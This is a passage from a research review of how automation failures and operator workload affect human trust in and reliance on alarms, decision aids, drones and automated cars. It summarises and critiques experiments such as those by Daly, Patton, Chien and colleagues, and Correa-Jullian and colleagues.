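| Chance of a fault when it is silent | 4.3% | 0% |

An operator who understood the first alarm would always comply with it but would still check the gauges when it was silent. An operator who understood the second could safely ignore the gauges when it was silent but might want to check them before shutting down a pump. A single trust rating combines trust in the alarm's warnings with trust in its silence, so it could be the same for both alarms even though operators should respond to them differently.

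The harm each error causes presumably affects trust as well. If a missed fault destroys a pump and a false alarm wastes a minute, most people would mind the miss more. In a series of process-control experiments in Japan, users seemed to care more about whether a failure was relevant to a critical risk than about the type of failure. An effect of harm would also be consistent with Yang's experiment, in which trust fell more after errors that led to a wrong answer. It would make any general ranking of misses and false alarms unreliable, because which error is more harmful depends on the job. Reid and colleagues found that sensitivity to misses also varies between countries.

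Misses are easier to overlook than false alarms, so an operator who doesn't check the gauges could keep trusting an alarm that misses many faults, while an equally unreliable alarm that often sounds when nothing is wrong annoys operators. Laboratory tasks that show every mistake on the screen make misses as noticeable as false alarms.

### Individual patterns of change

People differ widely in how much their trust changes. In Yang's experiment, when both the person and the aid were wrong, trust fell by an average of 4.2 points with a standard deviation of 4.2, so some participants must have lost much more trust than average while others barely reacted. Schwarz and colleagues likewise found three patterns in how comfortable drivers felt during their drives.

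An experiment with 130 people who used an automated threat detector found the same three types of people that Guo and Yang had found: Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. The groups differed in behaviour and performance as well as in their trust ratings, so the types are less likely to reflect only how people use a rating slider. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector's recommendations blindly.

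The researchers could predict a person's type from personal characteristics with 70% accuracy. How much better this is than guessing depends on the sizes of the groups. If 60% of people were Bayesian decision makers, guessing that type every time would be 60% accurate. The experiment also doesn't show that a person's type is fixed, because it tested only one system. Someone who swings between trust and distrust of a threat detector may have a steady opinion of their car's cruise control.

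Average trust ratings can hide different types of operators. If a third of a group loses 15 points after a failure and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 5 points, although nobody loses 5. Similarly, an average curve that drops and slowly recovers could come from some people recovering at once and others never recovering. Repeated ratings from each person can distinguish these cases, but most of the published results give only averages.

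### When the failure rate predicts trust

The failure rate predicts trust best when it stays constant, people can see whether each result was right, and the prediction is of a group's average trust after many trials. Yang's experiment met all three conditions. After the last trial, average trust was 56.6 with the 70% aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid. In their regression, each extra percentage point of reliability went with 1.32 more points of trust. Yang and colleagues attribute these differences to the number of failures, since each one lowered trust by about the same amount in all three groups.

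Recent events are a better guide to trust when researchers ask about it immediately after a success or failure, particularly if the question is about that event. Ayoub's ratings are the extreme case. Recent events should also matter more when the system has changed, because its long-run failure rate no longer matches its current one. But people may not notice the change. In the experiments with rising and falling reliability, the aid's initial reliability sometimes predicted trust better than its current reliability did.

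The failure rate often predicts an individual's trust poorly. Among people who used the 70% aid in Yang's experiment, the standard deviation of final trust was 25.7 points. That is about as large as the difference in average trust that the regression implies between users of a 70% aid and users of a 90% aid, which is about 26 points. The spread was smaller with the 90% aid, at 15.0 points. People may disagree more about mediocre automation because they can reasonably focus on either its successes or its failures. Part of the variation between people existed before they used the aid. With reliability held constant, people who scored 10 points higher on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation ended up with about 4.5 more points of trust in the aid.

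The failure rate is even less useful when failures are rare, because an operator whose alarm has failed once in two years can't form much of an impression of how often it fails. Their trust probably depends on when that failure happened, how much damage it did, and whether anyone explained it.

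## Experiments that vary the operator's workload

Making people busier often leads them to rely on automation more, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it changes their trust. The results conflict partly because some researchers impose a heavier task load while others only ask people how hard they worked, and because some measure trust while others measure behaviour. A heavier load also tends to make the work riskier or more difficult, and either could affect trust by itself.

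### Lower trust in one experiment, more reliance in another

*In Automation We Trust*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, describes an online experiment from 2016 in which 126 students were asked to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy. A map of earlier bomb attacks and enemy territory favoured one route, and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. After choosing, participants answered questionnaires about their trust in each source, their workload and the risk they perceived.

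People who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. Their trust was a quarter of a standard deviation lower for each standard deviation increase in workload. Perceived risk had no significant effect on trust in the map, though people who perceived more risk trusted the officer more. In *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, Pearson, Welk and colleagues also analysed the routes that the same participants chose, which did not vary significantly with workload or perceived risk.

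The researchers did not vary workload. Everyone did the same task once, and some found it more demanding than others. Distrust may therefore have raised workload, because someone who doubted the map had to think harder about the conflicting advice. The workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, also asks people how well they think they performed. Someone who felt they had chosen badly would get a higher workload score and might also blame the map.

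Pearson and colleagues suggest instead that working out whether a tool deserves trust takes effort, and that busy people have less effort to spare. The data fit this explanation no better than the others. The answers to the workload questions also agreed poorly with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.49, and researchers usually want at least 0.7). Such random noise tends to hide a relationship rather than create one, so the real link could be stronger than reported, but it is hard to know what the workload score was measuring.

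Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004), whom Pearson and colleagues cite as background, reported that people relied on automation more when workload was higher, which looks like the opposite result. Their experiment appears to be the one in Daly's (2002) master's thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, which Biros supervised. Daly did manipulate task load and measured both trust and behaviour.

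Forty officers and cadets directed simulated fighter aircraft against an attacking force. They could direct each aircraft by hand, which took at least three mouse clicks, or accept one or more of the system's recommendations at once. Half of them had about 2.5 times as many aircraft on each side as the other half. Daly also told half of each group that an enemy had attacked the computer system and that its recommendations might be unreliable. The table shows the results for the four groups of ten.

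| Briefing | Task load | Average trust (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reported attack | Low | 4.72 | 82% |
| No reported attack | High | 4.90 | 84% |
| Reported attack | Low | 3.54 | 42% |
| Reported attack | High | 3.38 | 62% |

Being briefed about the attack lowered trust by more than a point, but load hardly affected it. Averaged over the two briefings, trust was 4.13 under low load and 4.14 under high load. But among people who had heard about the attack, the heavier load raised the share of recommendations they accepted by 20 percentage points. They seem to have accepted advice they doubted because they had no time to do the work by hand. People who had not heard about the attack were already accepting more than four in five recommendations, so their acceptance rate had less room to rise.

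Most of the conflict between the two findings therefore disappears, because Biros, Daly and Gunsch found a change in reliance, which need not reflect a change in trust. The remaining conflict is that trust was lower among busier people in one experiment and unchanged in the other. Daly's experiment is better evidence about cause, but it had only 20 people under each load. The margin of error on the difference in trust is about 0.44 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Participants also rated their trust after the simulation ended, so their ratings could have missed an effect that lasted only while they were busy.

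### Difficulty, self-confidence and the choice to use automation

Patton ran three experiments in which people could turn automation on or leave it off. In the first, reported in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), about 150 students ran a simulated warehouse. They had to dispatch each truck as soon as it was full, with or without an automatic alert, while matching the codes on packages. Patton made the matching harder by using codes with similar letters.

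The harder codes lowered accuracy on the package task from 93% to 81%. Participants were not significantly more likely to use the truck alert with the harder codes, and their trust in it was 5.49 out of 10 with the easy codes and 5.35 with the hard ones. Because every participant experienced both conditions, this comparison is more precise than Daly's, and any drop in trust was probably smaller than 0.3 points. However, reported workload rose by only 0.22 on a five-point scale, so the experiment tested a mild increase.

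Participants' self-confidence did not fall significantly either, even though they performed worse. In Gao and Lee's model, the preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence, so people whose trust and self-confidence both stay the same have no reason to change their behaviour.

In the second experiment, 50 people tried to spot a hostile ship by watching how the ships on a screen moved. An automated aid highlighted suspicious ones. Adding ships made the automated task harder, rather than a separate task. People used the aid on 52% of trials with five ships and on 63% with 20. The difference was significant when Patton compared just those two conditions, but not across all four numbers of ships tested. People used the aid more with 20 ships even though it was less accurate, marking the right ship 62% of the time compared with 89% with five. This could still make sense, because people's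 own task had become harder too.

The third experiment was meant to separate how difficult the task was from how difficult it felt. Some of the 86 participants saw two ships and then 15, while others saw 28 and then 15. Patton expected 15 ships to feel harder after two than after 28. They didn't, so the experiment could not separate actual from perceived difficulty as intended.

It did produce large differences in behaviour. People used the aid on 45% of occasions with two ships, 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. The next table gives their ratings. (Patton's own table swaps the last two figures for self-confidence, but the text has them in the order that matches the reported differences.)

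| | First group, 2 ships | First group, 15 ships | Second group, 28 ships | Second group, 15 ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.21 | 3.49 | 3.34 |
| Self-confidence | 3.31 | 2.43 | 2.31 | 2.17 |

In the first group, trust was the same with 15 ships as with two, while self-confidence fell by almost a point. This comes close to showing directly how a harder task can increase reliance without increasing trust.

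Patton concludes in the abstract that perceived workload influenced the use of automation. The group averages partly support this, since perceived workload and use both rose sharply between two and 15 ships and changed little after that, but the regression does not. The number of ships predicted use, with 13 extra ships roughly doubling the odds that someone would turn the aid on. Lower self-confidence also predicted use, but perceived workload did not, even when the analysis left out the number of ships. So use depended on how hard the task was and how well people thought they could do it. People who felt busier than others facing the same number of ships were no more likely to turn the aid on.

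### Adding a separate task

Experiments that add a separate task or make one more demanding most closely resemble the case of the operator who takes over a colleague's screens, and their results are mixed.

Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) used a flight simulator in which people tracked a target while an imperfect warning system helped them monitor the aircraft. When tracking became harder, participants looked at the monitoring task less and trusted the automation less, as Sato (2020) recounts in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*. One possible reason is that participants faced no consequences for neglecting the monitoring, and so had little reason to form a careful opinion of the warning system.

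In a follow-up study, *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) concluded that a higher workload can raise trust when people have something to lose. However, members of the same research group later described the effect of workload under high risk as "adverse". Because these accounts differ so much, the experiment is weak evidence that workload either raises or lowers trust. Sato and colleagues' more recent experiment on interruptions found no effect on trust.

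Patton reviews two further experiments. Zhang and Yang (2017) found that people looked at the automated task less under a heavier load, but their trust and reliance didn't change. Chien and colleagues (2019) found that a heavier load increased trust and compliance (acting on the automation's alerts) but reduced reliance (assuming that all is well when it gives none), a difference that a single measure of "use" would have missed.

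The kind of extra task, as well as the amount, may affect trust. In *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, Phillips and Madhavan had 81 students look for knives in X-ray images of luggage with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Each student did one block of 200 images with a second task and one block without. Depending on the group, the second task was to count a word or a symbol in a text on the screen, or a word or a sound in a piece of music. The students filled in the Jian checklist after each block.

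| Second task | Trust without it | Trust with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a word in a text | 47.0 | 49.9 | +2.9 |
| Counting a symbol on the screen | 54.0 | 49.3 | −4.7 |
| Counting a word in songs | 63.5 | 59.8 | −3.7 |
| Counting a sound in music | 46.2 | 50.6 | +4.4 |

The changes differed significantly between groups (p = 0.014). Phillips and Madhavan suggest that some second tasks kept people alert enough to notice the aid's errors, which lowered their trust, while others let them become complacent. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and it could have fit almost any pattern.

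The ratings in the first column differ widely between the four groups, but all four were doing the same thing, without the second task, so the differences are probably mostly due to chance. Ratings then fell in the two groups that started highest and rose in the two that started lowest. Chance variation tends to produce this pattern, which is called regression to the mean. The significance test suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation, but it would be unwise to base a workplace's design on these four numbers until someone repeats the experiment.

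Averaged over the groups, trust was 52.7 without the second task and 52.4 with it. With the second task, students agreed with the aid slightly more often when it reported a knife (69% of the time, compared with 66% without the task) and about as often when it reported none.

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) asked 28 people to supervise either four or eight drones, and found no significant difference in trust or in responses to the system's recommendations. But reported effort rose only from 50.6 with four drones to 57.3 with eight, so the participants may not have been busy enough for the comparison to show much about how workload affects trust.

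### Roadworks and a car that never fails

A driving experiment by Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, avoids one common problem because the automation never made a mistake. Sixteen people aged 19 to 31 drove a simulated car that could steer itself and control its own speed. They could turn the automation on or off at any time, and expected a $5 bonus for finishing without an accident or traffic violation. Jeevanandam and Jain did not tell them the car could complete the whole route without error.

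Some stretches of road were quiet. Others had roadworks, with moving workers and a closed lane that forced traffic to merge. At red lights and stop signs the simulation paused, and drivers rated their trust in the automation, their workload and the risk of an accident from 0 to 100. Jeevanandam and Jain rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a separate model to each driver:

$$T(k+1) = a_T\,T(k) + b_T\,d(k) + c_T$$

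$$R(k+1) = a_R\,R(k) + b_R\,d(k) + c_R$$

$$W(k+1) = a_W\,W(k) + b_W\,d(k) + c_W$$

$T$ is trust, $R$ is perceived risk, $W$ is workload, and $k$ is time in seconds. Road complexity, $d$, is 1 in roadworks and 0 elsewhere. Each $a$ determines how much of the current level carries over to the next second, each $b$ is the effect of roadworks, and each $c$ produces a gradual drift.

A fourth rule covers reliance. The driver uses the automation if at least one of these conditions holds, and drives by hand otherwise:

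$$T > \theta_T \quad\text{or}\quad R < \theta_R \quad\text{or}\quad W > \theta_W$$

The thresholds $\theta$ differ between drivers. Because one condition is enough, an overloaded driver can turn the automation on without trusting it. Roadworks can therefore give a driver reasons to take over, by lowering trust and raising perceived risk, but also a reason not to, by raising workload.

The model fitted nine of the 16 drivers well, with a typical error of at most 0.1 for all three ratings. Among these nine, the mean and median of $b_T$ were negative and those of $b_R$ and $b_W$ were positive, so trust tended to fall in roadworks, and perceived risk and workload tended to rise. Jeevanandam and Jain did not estimate the uncertainty in these values, and nine drivers is a small group to generalize from.

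The fitted values of $a_T$ were close to 1, which means that trust changed slowly. If roadworks last $n$ seconds, trust at the end of them differs from what it would have been on a quiet road by

$$b_T\,\frac{1-a_T^{\,n}}{1-a_T}$$

After another $m$ seconds of quiet road, the remaining difference is $a_T^{\,m}$ times as large. For example, suppose a hypothetical driver with $b_T = -0.002$ spends a minute in roadworks. If $a_T$ is 0.99, trust drops by 9 points on the 100-point scale, and the difference shrinks to 5 points after a quiet minute. If $a_T$ is 0.999, trust drops by 12 points, and the difference is still 11 points after a quiet minute. Drivers answered in steps of five, so the recovery in the second case would not show in their answers.

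According to the fitted thresholds, workload contributed to changes in reliance for only one driver. Trust contributed for nine drivers, including that one, and perceived risk for five, two of whom were also among the nine. No threshold explained the behaviour of the remaining four. The workload result is also fragile. When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to that driver's whole drive, it reproduced 91% of the driver's behaviour. When they fitted it to the first half, it correctly predicted only 41% of the behaviour in the second, partly because the driver's reported workload hadn't changed during the first half.

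Jeevanandam and Jain attribute the weak role of workload to the lack of a secondary task. Merely watching the car may not have been demanding enough to make drivers want help, and a driver who also had to answer phone calls might behave quite differently. This explanation is plausible, so the experiment is not good evidence that workload has no effect on reliance.

The experiment is also a poor test of whether workload changes trust, because $W$ does not appear in the equation for $T$. Jeevanandam and Jain left it out because earlier research by Akash had found only a weak link between workload and trust. In their model, roadworks affect trust and workload separately, so the negative $b_T$ reflects an effect of roadworks.

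### Separating workload from risk and difficulty

A driver might trust the car less in roadworks because there is more to watch, which would be an effect of workload. But an accident also seems more likely there, and would be worse. The driver may also doubt that the car can cope with closed lanes and people in the road, however well it has handled everything else. Someone who held that opinion from the start and never changed it would still give lower trust ratings at every set of roadworks, because they would be rating the car on a part of the job they had never trusted it to do. Lee and See call this functional specificity, and it requires no effect of workload.

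Other experiments also changed more than the workload. Daly's busier participants had more aircraft to lose. In Patton's second experiment, adding ships made the task harder but also made the aid less accurate, so a fall in trust could have been a justified response to the aid's errors. In another experiment, people built pyramids with a robot and trusted it more when the cognitive load was high. But the high-load tasks also offered much larger rewards for good performance, so participants may have been responding to the stakes.

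Asking people about risk and workload separately, as Pearson and colleagues did, helps only a little, because the two ratings can be statistically distinct even if both depend on how people feel about the tool. A better approach is to vary workload and stakes independently while keeping the automated part of the work the same. Some people would then have a heavy workload with little at stake, and others a light workload with a lot at stake.

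Experiments that vary workload without changing the automated task give little support to the idea that workload reliably raises or lowers trust. Trust showed no clear change in Patton's warehouse experiment, Zhang and Yang's experiment, or the experiment on interruptions. Phillips and Madhavan found increases and decreases that nearly cancelled out. Karpinsky and colleagues found a decrease, and Chien and colleagues found an increase.

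The prediction that workload changes reliance but not trust fits the results best overall, but mainly because of two experiments, Daly's and Patton's third. Both made manual work harder, which gives people an obvious reason to hand it to the automation. When the extra load came from a separate task, as in the warehouse, people did not use the automation significantly more. This suggests that the control-room operator who takes over a colleague's screens will rely more on the alarm only if they notice that they can no longer keep up with the gauges. Patton's students did worse under the heavier load and apparently didn't notice.

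An average effect close to zero could also hide opposite effects in different people. Under a heavier load, some operators may trust an alarm more because they need it, while others may worry more about what it might miss. Researchers could check this by testing each person several times under each load and seeing whether trust consistently rises in some people and falls in others.

### Taking the load away again

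None of these experiments properly tests whether any effect of workload ends when the extra work ends, though some include part of what such a test would need.

Half of Phillips and Madhavan's students did the second task only in the first block, so their trust in the second block could show whether the added workload had a lasting effect. Phillips and Madhavan combined the two orders in their results, which balances out practice effects but hides this comparison. If the second task did have a lasting effect on trust, the ratings "without it" in the table would include some of that effect, and the changes would look smaller than they were.

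Patton's second group went from 28 ships to 15. Trust fell slightly, from 3.49 to 3.34 (p = 0.03), which might mean that the heavier load had temporarily raised it a little. But 15 ships is still demanding, and no comparison group stayed at 28, so trust may have declined over time regardless of workload. Self-confidence did not recover. If that result holds up, people could keep relying heavily on automation after a busy period because they still doubt themselves, without any lasting change in how much they trust the system.

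Jeevanandam and Jain's drivers passed in and out of roadworks several times while the automation worked perfectly, so they had no failures to learn from. The model can't show whether the effect on trust was temporary, because requiring $a_T$ to be less than 1 guarantees that the effect eventually fades. The raw ratings would be more informative. If a driver's trust returned to its earlier level at the first quiet junction after each set of roadworks, that would be good evidence that the roadworks had a situational effect, but it wouldn't show that workload caused it. To test workload itself, the researchers could keep the road the same and have drivers do mental arithmetic on some stretches.

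## Studies that combine failures and workload

To learn whether automation failures and operator workload change each other's effect on trust, researchers must vary both in the same experiment. Suppose missed faults lower trust in a pump alarm by 20 points on quiet shifts. On busy shifts, the same misses might lower it by 5, 20 or 35 points. Researchers would need at least four conditions to measure the difference, with a reliable alarm and a faulty one each tested on quiet and busy shifts.

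### What a combined design can show

The invented trust ratings below show three ways such an experiment could turn out. The quiet shifts are the same in each.

| | Quiet | Busy, first outcome | Busy, second outcome | Busy, third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm catches every fault | 80 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Alarm misses some faults | 60 | 55 | 70 | 40 |
| Effect of the misses | −20 | −20 | −5 | −35 |

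The interaction is the effect of the misses on busy shifts minus their effect on quiet ones:

$$I = (T_{\text{busy, faulty}} - T_{\text{busy, good}}) - (T_{\text{quiet, faulty}} - T_{\text{quiet, good}})$$

If $I$ is 0, the effects of failures and workload on trust add up. If it is +15, failures lower trust less when operators are busy, perhaps because the operators don't notice them. If it is −15, failures lower trust more, perhaps because a busy operator has no other protection against them.

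An interaction could also explain why experiments that vary only workload disagree. When $I$ is +15, being busy lowers trust in the good alarm by 5 points but raises trust in the faulty one by 10. Two experiments could therefore get opposite results because their alarms differed in quality.

*The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, describes a 2005 experiment by Wetzel whose results may resemble the third outcome. People trusted unreliable automation more under a light workload and reliable automation more under a heavy one. An aid's reliability matters more to people who depend on it.

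Chien and colleagues credit Daly with finding half of the same result, that heavy load reduced trust only when the automation was unreliable. The evidence for this is weak, because trust differed by only 0.16 points between two groups of ten people. Those people had also only heard about an attack on the system, rather than seen it fail. Daly found a much larger interaction between load and hearing about the attack in people's behaviour. Hearing about the attack lowered the share of recommendations people accepted by 40 percentage points under low load but by only 22 under high load. Daly concluded that heavy load weakens the link between trust and use.

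Interactions between failures and workload are hard to detect. The overall effect of failures is the average of two differences, one at each workload level, while the interaction is one difference minus the other. With four equal groups, the interaction's margin of error is twice as large, so researchers need four times as many people to measure it as precisely. A small experiment that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

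Workload can also depend on the failure rate, even when researchers vary the task load independently. A 2019 experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that people report more workload as they lose trust in unreliable automation. Researchers therefore need workload ratings for all four combinations of task load and failure rate, to check whether the faulty alarm raised workload even when the task load was low.

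### Army aviators with four tasks at once

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) varied both the automation's reliability and the task load. Seventeen US Army aviators, with an average of almost 2,200 flying hours, each did four trials of about five minutes on a simulator. They had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation whenever they liked, and the simulator also prompted them to do so when their performance dropped too low. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

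Neither the automation's reliability nor the task load condition significantly changed how much the aviators used the automation. Their reported workload did predict compliance, averaging 20.8 for tasks in which they followed a prompt and 15.9 for tasks in which they ignored one. Their trust ratings did not predict whether they followed prompts, whether they turned the automation on unprompted, or how long they left it on.

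Ranes and colleagues conclude that busy aviators accept prompts to save attention. This is plausible, but it rests on a correlation with rated workload. The task load that the researchers controlled had no clear effect, possibly because it hardly varied between trials. Difficulty followed the sequence 3-9-6-9-3 in some trials and 9-3-9-6-9 in others. If the stretches were equally long, average difficulty was 6.0 in the first kind of trial and 7.2 in the second. Every trial contained both easy and hard stretches, so a total for the whole trial would hide most of the effect of load.

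The difference in reliability may also have been hard to notice. The researchers varied reliability by adjusting how quickly the automation responded and how closely it kept to its targets, and an aviator handling four tasks over five minutes could easily miss the difference. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both versions "good enough".

Ranes and colleagues do not report whether trust differed between the 70% and 90% trials, the comparison that bears most directly on dynamic learned trust. They could have made this comparison, because the aviators filled in the Jian checklist after every trial. Their finding that reliability didn't affect use doesn't show whether it affected trust, since trust and use were apparently unrelated in this experiment.

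Even that lack of a relationship is uncertain. In a simple comparison of 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The correlation of 0.45 between trust and compliance in *Transparent systems, opaque results* would have fallen just short. (Four trials per person give the analysis somewhat more to work with, but the differences between people still come from only 17 of them.)

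The type of task made a much clearer difference. Aviators turned on the automation without a prompt in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only about 25 of 68 for communications or system monitoring. Resource management and tracking need constant attention, so automating them presumably frees more time.

In a companion experiment, reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues changed the display and how control was handed over, instead of the failure rate. A display that explained what the automation was doing raised the workload of 24 aviators without significantly changing their trust (p = 0.098). The aviators trusted the automation more when they could choose whether to hand over a task than when the system took it. The display result is some evidence that workload can rise without changing trust, though the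 measures of trust included reliance and where the aviators looked.

### Sixteen drivers and two kinds of automation

In 2022, researchers published an analysis of how 16 people used automation in a driving simulator. The drivers had to follow another car at a safe distance and stay in their lane despite gusts of wind, other traffic and pedestrians who sometimes stepped into the road. They started each drive with 500 points and lost 2 for each lapse in position and 100 for each pedestrian they hit. In four of the drives they could turn on automation, which controlled either speed alone or both speed and steering. Each kind came in a more reliable and a less reliable version.

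The researchers defined reliance as the share of the drive so far in which the driver had used the automation. If driver $i$ has turned it on $K$ times by time $t$, and the $j$th period of use runs from $s_j$ to $e_j$, then

$$R_i(t) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(e_j - s_j)$$

(The published formula numbers all the switching times in one sequence. Read literally, it also adds the periods when the automation was off, which is clearly not what the researchers meant.)

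Because $R_i(t)$ covers the whole drive so far, it changes slowly later on. A driver who uses the automation for the first 100 seconds and never again has a reliance of 1.00 at 100 seconds, 0.50 at 200 seconds and 0.14 at 700 seconds. The table gives the average values at the end of the drive.

| | More reliable | Less reliable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed control | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
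| Full control | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Difference | 0.09 | 0.11 | |

Reliability made almost the same difference to both kinds of automation, so there is no sign of an interaction. But this is little evidence about workload, because the researchers inferred workload from the type of automation. They reasoned that drivers with speed control had more work because they still had to steer, and suggested that this might explain why people used speed control more.

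That explanation seems doubtful. Drivers have the same work to do when either type of automation is off, and full control takes over more of that work than speed control does, so drivers who wanted relief should have used full control more. The researchers also suggested that drivers expected to lose fewer points with speed control, which fits the results better. Full control can fail in steering as well as in speed, so the type of automation may have changed what drivers feared from failures as much as it changed their workload.

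For about the first 50 seconds, drivers used the less reliable versions slightly more. After that, they used the more reliable versions more. The researchers took this as the time drivers needed to notice how well the automation worked. Drivers may have noticed a little sooner, because a running average lags behind behaviour. For the two averages to meet at 50 seconds, drivers must already have been using the more reliable versions more just before then.

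The analysis included no measure of trust. In a later poster on the same drivers, Bustamante Orellana and Kang estimated trust from performance, risk and reliance, and concluded that people need about 50 seconds to calibrate it. They chose the weights by how well the estimate predicted whether drivers would use the automation. Since past use was one of the inputs, good predictions may show only that drivers tend to keep doing what they were already doing. The 50 seconds are still best understood as a finding about reliance.

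Individual drivers also varied widely around these averages. The three with the best scores used the less reliable full control for 19% of the drive, while the two with the worst scores used it for 55%. These groups are very small, and the scores depended partly on how people used the automation, so it is unclear whether the poor drivers misjudged it or scored poorly because they left it on.

### Reliability and load in three countries

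The experiment by Chien and colleagues was far larger, with 120 students each from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. It appears to be the one that Patton cites as evidence that a heavier workload increases trust. The students supervised five simulated drones that flew to possible targets. At each one, an automated target finder marked the image red if a target was likely, yellow if uncertain and green if unlikely. Students could attack, declare the scene safe, or wait three seconds for a sharper picture.

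Red and green markings were right 80% of the time for both groups. Yellow ones were right 80% of the time for one group and 20% for the other, so overall reliability was 80% for the first group and 60% for the second. Every student did two ten-minute sessions, one with slow drones and one with drones that flew twice as fast and so reached targets more often. The fast sessions raised ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort.

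Reliability clearly affected trust. Heavier load slightly raised trust on only one of three groups of questions, the one about the target finder's performance (p = 0.05). Reliability explained about 3% of the variation in overall trust, and load explained about 0.6% of the variation in that group of questions. Reliability and load did not interact significantly. Composite trust rose significantly under the heavier load among Taiwanese and Turkish students but not among Americans.

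The reported results probably exaggerate the contrast between a strong effect of reliability and a weak effect of load. The published degrees of freedom imply that Chien and colleagues treated their 720 ratings as independent, although each of the 360 students gave two. Treating them this way overstates the evidence for reliability, which varied between students, and understates the evidence for load, which varied within them. If a student's two ratings correlated at 0.5, a corrected test would lower the F statistic for reliability from 19.1 to about 12.7, which is still strong, and raise the one for load from 3.8 to 7.7, with a p-value below 0.01.

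If load did raise trust, the cause may have been learning rather than being busy. Faster drones reached more targets, and Chien and colleagues suggest that the students trusted the target finder more because they had received more feedback on its decisions. But extra feedback should raise trust in a good target finder more than in a bad one, and the researchers found no such interaction, so feedback is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

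An interaction did appear in how often students asked for the sharper picture:

| Target finder | Slow drones | Fast drones |
|---|---|---|
| 80% reliable | 51.6% | 47.7% |
| 60% reliable | 45.3% | 43.5% |

Load reduced checking by about 4 percentage points with the better finder and 2 with the worse one (p = 0.006). Students unexpectedly checked the better finder more than the worse one, and Turkish students, who trusted the finder least, also checked it least. Using less checking as a measure of more trust would therefore have ranked both the finders and the countries wrongly.

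A heavier workload increased compliance with red and yellow markings but reduced reliance on green ones. Workload explained 42% of the variation in reliance, which is hard to believe given its very small effect on trust. The fast and slow sessions may have contained different mixtures of easy and difficult images, which would have changed how often the students agreed with the finder regardless of their workload.

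### Failures with and without a warning

In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) kept the failure the same and varied the conditions. Fifty people each did four drives of about five minutes in a simulated automated car. In every drive, the car at some point began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. In two drives, the screen showed a message to brake, and in the other two the driver got no prompt to brake. Each driver did one drive of each kind in light traffic and one in heavy traffic. Afterwards, drivers rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the car, how much they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it was. The table shows the average of the three ratings.

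| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic | Effect of heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4.96 | 4.35 | −0.61 |
| No warning | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0.00 |
| Effect of having no warning | −1.07 | −0.46 | |

The interaction between warnings and traffic was significant (p = 0.037). On average, traffic lowered trust only when there was a warning. Without one, trust was equally low in both kinds of traffic. These averages don't fit Correa-Jullian and colleagues' interpretation that a warning partly makes up for the loss of trust caused by traffic.

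Perhaps some drivers in heavy traffic were too busy to see the message, so their drive was no different from one without a warning. If this were the only effect of traffic, 57% of drivers would have had to miss it, since 0.61 is 57% of 1.07. That seems too many for a message in the middle of the screen. A warning may also have been less useful in heavy traffic, where braking or changing lanes is harder.

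Traffic, like roadworks, does not test workload alone, because it also makes a crash more likely. The drivers answered questions about workload after each drive, but the analysis of trust does not use their answers. Every drive included the same failure, so the experiment cannot show whether workload changes how the failure rate affects trust. It does suggest that workload can change how a car's way of communicating a failure affects trust.

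The failures also affected people's opinions beyond the individual drives. Before the experiment, 74% agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and afterwards only 28% did. No comparison group drove without failures, but boredom or practice is unlikely to explain such a large fall. The question was about automated vehicles in general, so people apparently drew a broad conclusion from one simulated car that failed four times in four drives.

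### How workload hides failures

An operator can learn from a failure only after noticing it, and extra tasks make operators less likely to notice. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people who did four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation watched for system malfunctions, and they had to spot any malfunction that the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

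When people had other tasks besides monitoring, those using automation with constant reliability became substantially worse after about 20 minutes at spotting the malfunctions it missed than those using automation with changing reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected these malfunctions very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. The number of tasks and the pattern of reliability therefore interacted, although in their effect on detection rather than trust. The number of tasks cannot be the whole explanation for the poorer detection, because both groups had the same tasks. Changes in reliability may have kept people watching the automation.

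In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In another pair of flight-simulator studies, people monitored the system much worse when its reliability was realistic, and their monitoring declined further as they gained experience with it, so an operator whose alarm has worked for months may be the least likely to notice when it fails.

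Guo and Yang's Beta model can show what this would do to trust. Let $q_s$ be the share of successes that the operator notices and $q_f$ the share of failures. With reliability $r$ and weights $w^s$ and $w^f$ for successes and failures, trust now settles at

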